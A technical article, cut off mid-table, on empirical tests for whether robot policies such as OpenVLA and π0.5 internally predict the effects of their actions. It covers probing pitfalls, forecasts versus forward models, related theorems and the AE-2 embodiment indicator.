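# Empirical Tests for Action-Effect Prediction Inside Robot Policies

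## Forward models, robot policies and the four things a test must tell apart

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into movement. In current research it is usually one large neural network that takes in camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, and outputs motor commands. Engineers train most such networks to imitate recordings of people steering robots, and the training scores only how closely the output matches the recorded movements. The network may also learn to predict how the robot's movements will change its sensor readings. Researchers test for this by reading the network's internal activity, altering its inputs and comparing its predictions with what then happens.

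A robot's gripper has stopped two centimetres to the left of a cup, and the policy has been instructed to push the cup right. It outputs a command to move the gripper five centimetres to the right. In the next camera image, the gripper will be further right and the cup will have moved about three centimetres. What inside the network, if anything, corresponds to that image?

The network may predict nothing about where the cup will end up. A rule such as "gripper left of cup, told to push right, so move right" yields the correct command without that information. Alternatively, the network's activity might carry the information that the cup will shortly be further right, because scenes like this one nearly always continued that way in the recordings. Or it might carry information about how the outcome depends on the action, such as that the cup shifts if the gripper moves right, stays put if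 the gripper rises, and topples if the gripper comes in high and fast. Someone watching the robot could not tell which of these networks was running it, since all of them push the cup.

### Three conditional distributions

Let $o_t$ be the observation at time $t$ (images plus any joint readings), $s_t$ the full state of the robot and its surroundings, $a_t$ the action and $\ell$ the instruction. A forward model maps the current state and a given action to the expected next observation:

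$$p(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The action is an input here, so one can put in any action at all, including one the robot would never take in that state. In a policy the action is the output:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

An on-policy forecast has no action in it anywhere. It gives what usually happens next when the policy acts as it normally does:

$$p_\pi(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

If the image shows everything that matters about the state, the forecast is just the forward model averaged over the policy's own choices:

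$$p_\pi(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, \ell) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o_t, \ell)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a)$$

Suppose the policy pushes right in 95 of 100 such scenes and lifts the gripper in the other five, and that a push shifts the cup nine times in ten while a lift never does. The forecast gives the chance of a shifted cup as 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The forward model gives 0.9 for a push and 0 for a lift. A tester who watches only pushes is comparing 0.86 with 0.9 and will have trouble telling the forecast from the forward model. They are much easier to tell apart on a lift, where the forecast is still about 0.86 and the forward model gives 0.

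The robotics literature makes the same distinctions under other names. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy, "forward dynamics", "inverse dynamics" (which action led from one observation to another) and "visual planning" (predicting future frames from past frames and the instruction). Visual planning has the form of an on-policy forecast, but a network that learned it from demonstrations forecasts what the demonstrators would do next. The two forecasts match only to the extent that the policy imitates the demonstrators well. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) introduces its subject with Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which separates seeing, $P(y \mid x)$, from doing, $P(y \mid do(x))$. A forward model has to supply $P(y \mid do(x))$, whereas a forecast is knowledge of the seeing kind.

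An imitation-trained policy might lack a forward model because imitation training never scores the network on predicting the next observation, even though the training data includes it. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that one recorded trajectory supplies training examples for both a policy (history, task and action) and a dynamics model (history, action and next observation).

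Two complications affect any test. First, the definition refers to states, but the robot has only observations, and a side view does not show whether the cup is full. A network that mispredicts how far a full cup slides may have a good forward model but too little information. Second, the action is a command, and the resulting movement can differ from it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) describes how nearly all imitation-trained policies output a target position, which separate servo loops convert into motor torque, and the policy gets no information about how they do this. When the policy commands a five-centimetre push against a heavy cup, the arm may move only four, and a correct forward model has to account for the difference.

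### Efference copy

Neuroscientists have long asked the same question about animals. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, an internal copy of that command, the efference copy, can go to other circuits, which use it to predict what the senses are about to register. Zhang and Deng describe the leading account of the cerebellum, in which a predictor forecasts each command's consequence before the sensory signals arrive and recalibrates from its own errors within minutes, for instance to adjust to a heavier door. The same idea underlies the usual explanation of why people cannot tickle themselves, as well as related experiments on mice. It also offers a way to separate reafference (sensory change an animal causes itself) from exafference (all other sensory change). The forward model is the computation that turns the efference copy into a prediction, so a network could have the copy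 without having a forward model.

### What a tester can reach in each kind of policy

Most of the policies under test are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions. In an action-only policy, this further training targets only actions, with no loss on future observations.

OpenVLA is the simplest to describe, and its code and weights are public. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), it combines two image encoders with the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Each action consists of seven numbers. The designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and assigned each bin one of the language model's little-used tokens, so the network outputs an action as a sequence of seven tokens. The training loss covers only these action tokens. *What Can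 RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) specifies that the input at each step is a single image and the instruction, with no history. OpenVLA therefore has no record of the command it just issued, so it lacks anything like an efference copy between steps.

Within a step, a tester has a partial substitute. The network writes its seven tokens in order, and each becomes input for the next, so she can overwrite them or append a complete action of her own and let the network continue from there. It then matters where she reads the network's activity, because information in this architecture flows only forward along the sequence, and the image and instruction come first. The activity at those positions is the same whatever action follows. If a probe (a small model trained to read some quantity from a frozen network's activity) finds the cup's future position there, the position it finds cannot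 change with the action.

A second type of VLA outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before it queries the policy again. $\pi_{0.5}$, which *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) introduced, takes images from several cameras, joint readings and an instruction. It first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and refines it. In training, the designers mix the recorded chunk $a$ with noise $\omega$,

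$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and teach the network to compute the direction $\omega - a$ that separates the two. In use, ten such refinement steps turn pure noise into a chunk. A separate set of weights, the action expert, does this work. It draws on the activity of the vision-language part, while nothing flows back the other way. The successor described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) keeps the design and enlarges the action expert to 860 million parameters.

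The action expert receives a scene and a partly denoised command, which are the inputs a forward model needs. But it is trained to produce a cleaner command, and its loss doesn't include the next image. The subtask text doesn't predict the next image either, since "pick up the plate" specifies a task without describing what the cameras will record.

Chunks also change what "next observation" means. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the internals of six robot policies, reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs 50 actions per pass. Its mobile robots run at 50 commands a second, so a full chunk lasts one second. Zhang and Deng note that only the servo loops respond to a disturbance in the middle of a chunk. In such a policy, it makes sense to look for a prediction of the image at the next query, given the whole sequence of actions leading up to it.

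GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's policy for humanoid and other robots, also denoises a chunk of actions. Researchers can inspect its internals too. The six-policy study ran more than 164,700 episodes with it and trained 87 sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal activity into more readable components.

World-action models (WAMs) train on future observations as well as actions. Many of them generate the future frames as images, so a tester can compare predicted frames with real ones without using a probe. Lu and colleagues describe two main designs: one generates future frames and actions jointly, and the other generates the frames first and then infers which actions would produce them. In the second design, the frame predictor has no action input to replace, so a tester can only alter the frames and observe how the actions change.

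The survey defines a WAM as "explicitly modeling how actions affect future states", but its equation takes only past observations and the instruction as inputs, and outputs both frames and actions. A perfect joint distribution over frames and actions would contain a forward model, because dividing it by the policy gives the distribution of frames conditioned on actions. A trained network is not guaranteed to contain an accurate forward model for actions that rarely or never followed a given scene in its training data.

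| Type of policy | Inputs a tester can set | Where she can put in a different action | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLA with action tokens (OpenVLA) | One image, instruction | The action tokens, already written or appended | Seven tokens, with a probability for each bin |
| VLA that denoises a chunk ($\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T) | Images, joint readings, instruction, starting noise | The partly denoised chunk, inside the action expert | An action chunk; for $\pi_{0.5}$ also text |
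| WAM, joint design | Past observations, instruction | The action part, where the design allows her to hold it fixed | Future frames or their encoding, and actions |
| WAM, frames first | Past observations, instruction | Nowhere before the frames exist | Future frames or their encoding, then actions |

### The four hypotheses

For any of these policies, four accounts of what is going on inside are worth separating.

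1. No prediction. The network maps the scene to a command, and its activity holds nothing about how the scene will change. The next image will of course resemble the present one, and a network that encodes the present image gets that much for free.
2. An on-policy forecast only. The activity carries the information that the cup will soon be further right. If a tester replaces the push with a lift and keeps the scene the same, the forecast still has the cup moving right.
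3. Action-conditioned prediction that plays no part in behaviour. Replace the push with a lift and the predicted cup stays where it is, as the real one would. But the prediction is idle, and a tester who erased or corrupted it would see the robot carry on as before. A WAM could end up like this if its frame-generating part learned real dynamics and its action-generating part ignored them.
4. Action-conditioned prediction used in perception or control. Corrupt the prediction and behaviour changes in a way that fits the corruption. If the network wrongly predicts that a gentle push will topple the cup, the robot pushes lower or more slowly, or picks another action.

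The answer may differ between parts of the image. A command moves the gripper across the camera's view in a regular way that appears in every recording, but its effect on the cup depends on contact, friction and weight. A policy might well have action-conditioned predictions for its own arm but only a forecast that ignores the action, or no prediction at all, for the objects it touches.

### Why the difference matters

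Engineers would like to check the consequences of a movement before the robot makes it. Oh lists avoiding dangerous actions among the main uses of a world model, and Zhu describes scoring candidate actions by simulating where each would lead. Both uses need predictions that depend on the action. For example, a safety check might show the predicted next image before the arm moves. If a faulty command would swing the gripper left into a glass, but the network has only an on-policy forecast, the check will show the cup sliding right, as usual, and approve the command.

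Lu and colleagues call most VLAs "primarily reactive" because training never requires them to model how alternative actions would change what follows. That accurately describes the training, but the tests are needed to check whether the networks have learned such a model anyway.

The other interest comes from research on whether AI systems could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws fourteen "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. The one for embodiment, AE-2, has two requirements. The system must have a model of how its outputs change its inputs, covering at least "some systematic effects", and it must rely on that model when it perceives or controls its movements. Outputs are movements and inputs are sensations, and the report equates an output-input model with a forward model. Only the fourth hypothesis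 therefore satisfies AE-2. An idle forward model fails the second requirement. The first requires only "some" systematic effects, so a policy that predicted only its own arm might meet it.

Butlin and colleagues' report is stricter than an engineer would be about how a system must use its predictions of action effects. It separates planning from perception and control, because the Go program AlphaGo also evaluated the expected results of its moves and nobody would call it embodied. The uses it has in mind are distinguishing self-caused changes from external ones, or correcting a limb's position while it is still moving. A robot that simulated three pushes and chose the best would greatly interest an engineer, but that alone would not satisfy AE-2.

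In the 2023 report, a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no single indicator is decisive, so this one is not a test for consciousness. Butlin, Long, Bayne and colleagues published a journal version in 2026. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) accepts that the indicators in that version have evidential value, but argues that they leave open whether there is any subject there to be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), another framework for assessing AI systems, includes a criterion related to AE-2 but more demanding, under the heading "mastery of sensorimotor contingencies". To meet it, a system would have to anticipate how its actions change its sensory input and show surprise when the usual pattern breaks.

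Butlin and colleagues tried their indicator on real systems and mostly could not reach a verdict. They considered a robot policy that worked under the language model PaLM-E and had learned by imitating human control. Its input included some past observations, so it could in principle notice that a block it was pushing east was drifting north, and correct for that. But they doubted that it could compare what it observed with what its own actions should have produced. OpenVLA has even less information to use, since it receives one image and no history. They also considered a simulated rodent with 38 degrees of freedom, trained by trial and error, whose recurrent network could plausibly have held a model of its own body. Its tasks may have needed only a set of fixed movements such as running and rearing, so its success did not show whether it used such a model. They concluded that architecture,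 training and behaviour together may not reveal whether a system relies on such a model, and that finding out would require methods that examine the network's hidden layers.

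## How a policy without a forward model can still appear to predict

The most direct way to examine the hidden layers is to train a probe on them. A tester records the network's activity while the robot works, along with the robot's sensor readings a moment later, and trains the probe to predict the readings from the activity. The probe may do well on fresh recordings even if the network encodes only the present scene and doesn't predict what its action will do. This is because the policy chooses the action based on the scene, so the scene largely determines the action and, through it, what happens next.

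### A forecast from position alone

For example, a policy might control a robot on a rail whose position $x$, measured from a target, varies across the recordings. The policy outputs $a = -0.5x$, and the position changes by $a$, so each step takes the robot halfway to the target. The policy's hidden state holds only $x$. A probe that multiplies $x$ by −0.5 predicts every change in position exactly, so its $R^2$, the share of the variance in those changes that the predictions account for, is 1.

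The probe has learned the policy's rule, and the hidden state contains nothing about what commands do. If we reverse the motor's wiring, every command moves the robot the wrong way and the change becomes $+0.5x$, but a new probe trained on new single-step recordings again scores 1 from the same hidden state.

Now let the tester add a random amount $\varepsilon$ with variance 1 to each command, without informing the network:

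$$\Delta x = -0.5x + \varepsilon.$$

The part that depends on $x$ has variance 0.25 × 4 = 1, the total variance is 2, and the best possible $R^2$ from $x$ falls to 0.5. This drop alone doesn't show that the network lacks a forward model, because a network with a perfect one would also score 0.5 without access to the noise. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to feed the executed action, including the noise, into the network. A forward model then scores 1, while an on-policy forecast stays at 0.5. The noise also has to be large enough to separate these scores, because with a noise variance of 0.01 the forecast would still score 0.99.

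However, the effect equals the command on the rail, so the probe can also score 1 on a network that only keeps a copy of the executed command. Such a network would have something like an efference copy but no forward model. Ruling this out requires a target that differs from the command.

### A push that may not reach the block

A gripper starts at 0 and moves right by $a$, which is 1 or 3. A block stands at $b$, which is 2 or 4. If the gripper reaches the block, it pushes the block along, so the block's displacement is $\max(0, a-b)$. All four combinations are equally common, and the hidden state holds $a$ and $b$ as two separate numbers. The best linear probe for the displacement predicts $0.5 + 0.25a - 0.25b$.

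| Block at | Gripper moves | Real displacement | Additive prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the real displacement is 3/16, which gives $R^2$ = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. That score would look respectable, even though the probe misses how the movement's effect depends on the block's position. Its formula adds half a unit of displacement for the longer movement wherever the block is, but the longer movement actually shifts the near block by a whole unit and does not move the far one.

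The missing third is this interaction between action and scene. A linear probe can recover it only if the network has already combined $a$ and $b$ nonlinearly, for instance by computing $\max(0, a-b)$. A nonlinear probe could combine them itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the network. Four cases are also too few to test this, because almost any nonlinear mixing of $a$ and $b$, even in an untrained network, would let a linear probe fit all four. A real test needs many distances, combinations held out from the probe's training, and an untrained network for comparison.

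A contact target doesn't help if the policy always makes the same choice in the same scene. Suppose the policy moves 3 when the block is near and 1 when it is far. Then only the second and third rows of the table occur, and $b$ alone predicts the displacement perfectly. Anyone who probes OpenVLA's hidden states for future observations has to rule out the same explanation.

### What to change in the test

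Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, puts a number on what a forecast must miss. Let $H$ be everything the network has received so far, $A$ an action that the tester draws for the evaluation, and $Y$ the outcome. Measure a predictor's error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outcomes under each action and the predicted one. For a predictor $g$ that does not take the action into account, the smallest achievable error is

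$$\min_{g}\ \mathcal{E}(g) = I(A; Y \mid H),$$

the information that the action carries about the outcome once the history is known. An exact forward model has an error of zero.

In the block example, with both movements equally likely, the action provides one bit of information about the near block's displacement and none about the far block's, so the forecast loses half a bit on average. If the tester instead uses actions chosen by the policy, and the policy always chooses the same action in the same scene, the action adds no information beyond $H$. The smallest possible error is then zero, and a forecast can look perfect no matter how many recordings the tester collects.

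The formula shows that the tester must vary the action independently of the scene, as injected noise does, and must choose moments when the action matters. A test with every object out of the gripper's reach cannot reveal a forecast about objects, so the targets should depend on contact.

An even better test is to try several actions from the same state. With the near block, switching from the short movement to the long one raises a forward model's prediction by 1, the additive formula's by 0.5 and a forecast's by 0. With the far block, the increases are 0, 0.5 and 0. The near block therefore distinguishes a forward model from a forecast, and the far block distinguishes it from the additive formula. Simulators make this test practical because the tester can restore one exact state several times and execute a different action each time, a method called same-state branching. A physical robot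 never gets quite the same scene twice, so tests on one have to rely mainly on injected noise.

Random actions also help when recordings don't determine an action's effect, which Yu proves can happen in two ways. The demonstrator may never have taken the action in that situation, or may have chosen it using something the network cannot observe. For example, an operator who knows which cups are full might push those gently. Gentle pushes in the recordings would then barely move cups, partly because the cups are heavy. A network trained on these recordings would underestimate how far a gentle push moves an empty cup, even though it received every action as an input. If the tester assigns pushes at random, gentle pushes are no longer linked to full cups.

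### Models that receive the action

Giving a model the action as an input does not guarantee that it will learn to use it. In driving data, for example, the action is often predictable from the past, because a car's speed and rate of turn usually change little in half a second. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Does the Action Matter?*, trained networks to forecast a street scene about half a second ahead, with each pixel labelled as a category such as road, car or pole. All the networks received the last four labelled frames, and some also received the car's speed and rate of turn. On the Cityscapes recordings, the best network with actions scored 59.5 out of 100 for overlap with the true labels, against 57.0 for the network without them. In a synthetic world where the upcoming action differed from the previous one in 70% of cases, the scores were 88.0 with actions and 60.0 without.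 The same design therefore gained 28 points from the action in the synthetic world but only 2.5 on Cityscapes, where the action was easier to predict from the past.

A network can gain little from its action input and still depend on it. When Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo gave the best Cityscapes network an action from an unrelated drive, its score fell by 23 points, far below the score of the network without actions. They caution that such a drop shows how strongly the forecast depends on the action, but not whether it depends on it correctly. Some of the drop may come from the input being unusual, such as a high speed straight after a standstill.

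In robot data, goals have a similar effect. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that a model trained on an expert's runs can settle on

$$\hat{p}(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) \approx p_\pi(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$$

wherever the expert's choices are narrow. The model's prediction, on the left, has become an on-policy forecast with the expert as the policy $\pi$, and the supplied action $a_t$ has dropped out. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the expert nearly always heads for the block when far from it. The researchers held the state fixed, swapped the action and measured how far the model's predicted representation moved. Across four environments it moved less in the regions where the goal most constrained the expert. This fits the degenerate solution without proving it, since a smaller response can also be the right one.

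They also gave models the exact positions of everything instead of images and set them new goals built from familiar positions and movements. When a goal needed only free movement, the models planned as well as before or better. On every goal that involved handling an object, they planned worse, and their prediction errors often grew tenfold to a thousandfold. Free movement resembles the rail example, where a command has nearly the same effect everywhere. The result of handling an object depends on the combination of action and scene, which the expert's runs may never have contained.

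Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, found a model that had almost completely stopped using the action, and they tried a remedy. The model predicts an encoding of the future observation instead of an image. An encoder turns past observations into an internal state, a predictor moves that state forward, and training pulls the result towards the encoding that a slowly updated copy of the encoder makes from the recorded future. The action enters at a single point, the matrix that drives each predicted step:

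$$H(a) = H_0 + a H_1, \qquad a \in \{-2, -1, 0, 1, 2\}.$$

$H_0$ stands for what happens regardless of the action, and $H_1$ for what the action adds. After training on recorded futures, $H_1$ was about 3% of the size of $H_0$, so the predictions for the five actions were nearly identical.

Radha and Goktas argue that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the predictor can match it without using the action. Their argument also requires that either the action can be inferred from past observations or the encoding leaves out whatever the action changed. The encoding can leave this out here because the encoder learns along with the predictor, and training does not penalise it for discarding what the predictor cannot match. An image-predicting model cannot do the same because its target is fixed.

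To remedy this, they changed the targets. They took the simulator's state at the moment of prediction, ran the simulator forward with a fresh random sequence of actions, and trained the model to match the encoding of the resulting future. Two action sequences from the same state now lead to two different targets, so a predictor that ignores the action cannot match both. After this training, $H_1$ was as large as $H_0$ (a ratio of 1.00 ± 0.15 over three runs).

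Predictions could still move in the wrong direction when $H_1$ is large, so they also tested whether the model could predict which way a hidden velocity would point five steps ahead. Always guessing the more common answer scores 0.53. The model scored 0.77 with the correct actions, 0.73 with no actions, and 0.64 with wrong ones. Wrong actions lowered the score, so the predictions do depend on actions. But the correct actions added only about 0.04 to the score without actions, and most of the model's success came from the observations, much as in the driving study.

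The new targets did not work for every design. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with the same targets and about as many trainable parameters scored 0.53 whatever actions it received. Recurrent networks trained directly on the velocity question reached about 0.95, so the design could handle the task. The new targets removed the easy way of ignoring the action but did not ensure that a network would learn to use it. They also require a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, so they cannot be produced from ordinary robot recordings alone.

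Standard evaluations are unlikely to detect when a policy only appears to predict. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for predictive robot models, describes the benchmarks' coverage of counterfactuals as thin.

### Does competence imply a model?

One argument for skipping these tests is that a robot that succeeds at many different tasks must know what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of that claim in *General agents contain world models*.

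Their agent receives a goal made of sub-goals to achieve in order, possibly with alternatives joined by "or". The longest sequence has $n$ sub-goals, which they call the depth. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

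$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P$ = 0.9, $\delta$ = 0.1 and a depth of 21, the error is at most 0.1.

The proof works by offering the agent bets, without looking inside it. Suppose, as before, that the robot's push shifts the cup nine times in ten, but a questioner doesn't know that figure. She sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can step left and then make ten pushes of which at most $r$ shift the cup, or step right and then make ten pushes of which more than $r$ shift it. The scene is reset after each push. A competent agent chooses its first step to match the likelier outcome. At $r$ = 8 it steps right, because the probability of more than eight successes is 0.74. At $r$ = 9 it steps left, because the probability of nine or fewer is 0.65. From the switch at nine, the questioner can infer that a push succeeds with a probability between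 about 0.84 and 0.93, and more pushes would narrow the range.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a forward model to act optimally. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, even an optimal agent's choices place no useful bound on any transition probability. For example, an agent that has to shift the cup in one step would push it rather than lift it even if pushes worked only one time in five, as long as lifting was less likely to work.

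Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that a probe would find a prediction inside the network. The estimate comes from many queries with different goals, each of which reveals only which of two outcomes the agent favours, so no single pass through the network has to contain the probability itself, let alone a predicted image. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the policy contains a model but do not show that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Their experimental agent also learned from the trajectories of a random policy in a world of 20 states, so the actions in its training data did not depend on the scene, whereas a demonstrator's actions do.

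Current robot policies do not clearly meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails if a robot breaks a glass, because it cannot undo the damage. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these two assumptions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The agent's goals still refer to the true state of the world, so it can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This limits what the extension can show about a robot's predictions of its own sensor readings.

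The competence that the theorem requires is another obstacle. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out up to five instructions in a row, *FluentAct* (2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ completes the first instruction in 94.8% of runs and all five in 72.1%. The figures for OpenVLA are 91.3% and 43.5%. Even under the generous assumptions that these chains are the right kind of goal and that a perfect agent would always finish them, $n$ = 5 and $1-\delta$ = 0.721 would allow an error of 0.42 for a transition that happens half the time, which is close to no information. Results are worse on longer tasks. *Behavior-Skill* (2026) reports that recent VLAs typically exceed 80% on short benchmarks, while the best published result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of long household tasks, is 31.4%.

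Greater depth doesn't help an imperfect agent indefinitely. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a deterministic agent that looks only at the current state and is not optimal. The paper proposes guarantees for single transitions, so that an agent's competence at goals that depend on one push would certify its knowledge of that push alone. This suits robots better, since their skills are uneven. But the procedure checks its estimate against the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

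The theorem's goals are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen next or eventually, and VLAs can be trained to take instructions in such a language. The best policy trained this way in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) completed all five tasks in 62.3% of CALVIN chains. But "push the cup ten times and have it move at most nine" is very different from "pick up the plate". If a policy handled such goals badly, its first step would reflect how it interprets unfamiliar instructions as much as what it has learned about cups.

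## Reading future observations from a policy's hidden states

Probing avoids the problem of unfamiliar instructions because the tester examines the network's activity and doesn't need the network to pursue any special goal. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the policy, so that only the probe learns anything.
2. Run recorded episodes through the policy and save the activity after several layers. In OpenVLA each layer outputs 4,096 numbers for every image patch and every word. Testers usually average over positions, which leaves one vector $h_t$ per time step.
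3. Choose what the probe should predict, such as a cup's position, and how many steps ahead. The number of steps is the horizon, $K$.
4. For each layer and horizon, fit a linear probe $\hat{y} = W h_t + b$ by minimising its squared error on some of the episodes.
5. Score the probe on the remaining episodes.

Predicting the next camera image, or an encoding of it, is far too easy a test. Suppose a cup's position varies across the recordings with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the cup moves about 0.5 cm per step. A probe that outputs the present position has a mean squared error of about 0.25 cm², against a variance of about 100 cm², so its $R^2$ for the next position is about 0.9975. This score is no evidence of prediction, because the policy has to encode the present position to act. If the target is the change in position, the same probe is equivalent to one that always predicts no movement,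 and its $R^2$ is at most 0.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a real policy in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They probed OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of eight actions. A probe for a mug's present position along one horizontal axis scored 0.82 when its output was used unchanged to predict the mug's position eight steps later. Adding a prediction of the change raised the score only to 0.86. For the mug's height, which changes a lot when the robot lifts it, the scores were 0.64 and 0.95. Scoring the predicted change directly removes the credit a probe gets when the position barely changes. However, the probe could still be relying on the present position, which predicted the change perfectly for the robot on the rail.

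### The OpenVLA study

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used the change as their target. They took 400 episodes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with 100 from each of its four sections and 66,931 steps in all. They saved OpenVLA's activity after layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 and averaged it over the image patches. The target was the change in the image embedding, the encoding of the image that enters the language model before its first layer. They averaged this over the patches too:

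$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t, \qquad K \in \{1, 3, 10, 30\}.$$

They fitted linear probes and small neural networks with two layers. Their baseline was a set of probes that received only the present embedding $e_t$. If those did equally well, OpenVLA's own layers would have added nothing that a probe couldn't get from the encoded image. The best probes with access to the layers' activity had these scores on the test data:

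| LIBERO section | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

All sixteen scores beat the baseline. The best one-step probes used layer 7, the earliest layer tested, and the best probes for 10 and 30 steps used layer 15 or 22. The neural-network probes never did significantly better than the linear ones. Scores did not improve significantly at horizons beyond 30 steps, and they fell after about 100 steps.

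Molinari and colleagues also compared versions of OpenVLA. In an early checkpoint, the activity often gave better predictions than the embeddings, but sometimes gave worse ones. In versions trained further on LIBERO itself, the activity was usually better, but by a smaller margin than in the main model. They conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model that emerges with large-scale pretraining. The LIBERO results fit this conclusion a little awkwardly, since one might expect networks trained on those tasks to predict them better. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the target is an embedding, and the embeddings may differ between versions.

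I would put more weight on the horizons.

OpenVLA issues one command per step, so a 30-step change results from 30 commands, and the network has yet to compute 29 of them when the tester records its activity. A probe that predicts this change is mostly predicting the commands the robot will receive over the next second and a half. The scores in the table are therefore highest where they are least informative about the effect of the current command, and lowest at one step, where they bear on it most directly.

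The paper models the robot and its surroundings as a closed loop under a fixed policy, $e_{t+1} = F(e_t)$. It proves that, under certain assumptions, one can predict any later quantity from enough features of $e_t$. $F$ does not take an action as input, so the theorem, too, concerns on-policy forecasts.

They read OpenVLA's activity at the image patches, where it cannot depend on the action that follows, and they never varied the action for a given scene. The results fit an on-policy forecast at least as well as a forward model.

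Averaging over patches also hides where things happen. If each patch's vector described only its contents, moving a cup from one patch to another would leave the average unchanged. Real encoders include some information about position, but a large arm moving across the view will still tend to change the average more than a small cup does.

Molinari and colleagues describe OpenVLA as a product of "policy-based RL" (reinforcement learning), counting imitation as a special case. OpenVLA learned from recorded demonstrations, without trying actions and receiving rewards. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether learning by trial and error produces a world model.

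### AdaPolicy

An imitation-trained policy can learn to encode more about the future without being given future images as targets. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained an action-only policy of this kind in October 2026. Its training includes the action chunk after the current one.

The network compresses the image features and joint readings into a set of vectors called the condition state. Its action head takes these vectors and a noisy action chunk, and outputs a cleaner chunk and an updated set of vectors called the evolved state. In an ordinary policy of this design, training does not constrain the evolved state. In AdaPolicy, a second action head produces the next chunk using the evolved state as its only information about the scene. The second head's weights are a slow-moving average of the first head's, so training can reduce the error on the next chunk only by improving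 the evolved state. The robot runs without the second head.

Yang and colleagues found that the ordinary policy's evolved state was almost a copy of its input, the current condition state. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.9977, compared with 0.9650 in AdaPolicy. Similarity to the next chunk's condition state rose from 0.6458 in the ordinary policy to 0.9424 in AdaPolicy, which they interpret as the evolved state moving forward in time.

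Some of that rise must have another cause. AdaPolicy's figures correspond to angles of about 15 and 20 degrees, so its current and next condition states are at most about 35 degrees apart, which means their similarity is at least 0.82. The same reasoning gives a similarity of at most 0.70 for the ordinary policy. (Both bounds treat the reported averages as if they came from single vectors.) AdaPolicy's successive inputs to the action head are therefore more alike to begin with, so the evolved state is closer to the next one even if it hardly moves.

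The probes give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an object's future position in the image, using one block-stacking task from RoboTwin 2.0 and ten tasks from MetaWorld, both simulated benchmarks. They compared AdaPolicy with the ordinary policy, a version trained to match features of the future image, and a version that output chunks twice as long. The errors below are in pixels and come from probes on the evolved state.

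| Policy | RoboTwin, 16 steps | 32 steps | 48 steps | MetaWorld, 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 11.60 | 18.05 | 17.62 | 1.33 | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| Future image features | 10.36 | 15.75 | 16.11 | 1.33 | 2.26 | 3.61 |
| Double-length chunk | 10.41 | 16.06 | 15.70 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 3.73 |
| AdaPolicy | 8.05 | 10.87 | 9.44 | 1.43 | 2.35 | 3.24 |

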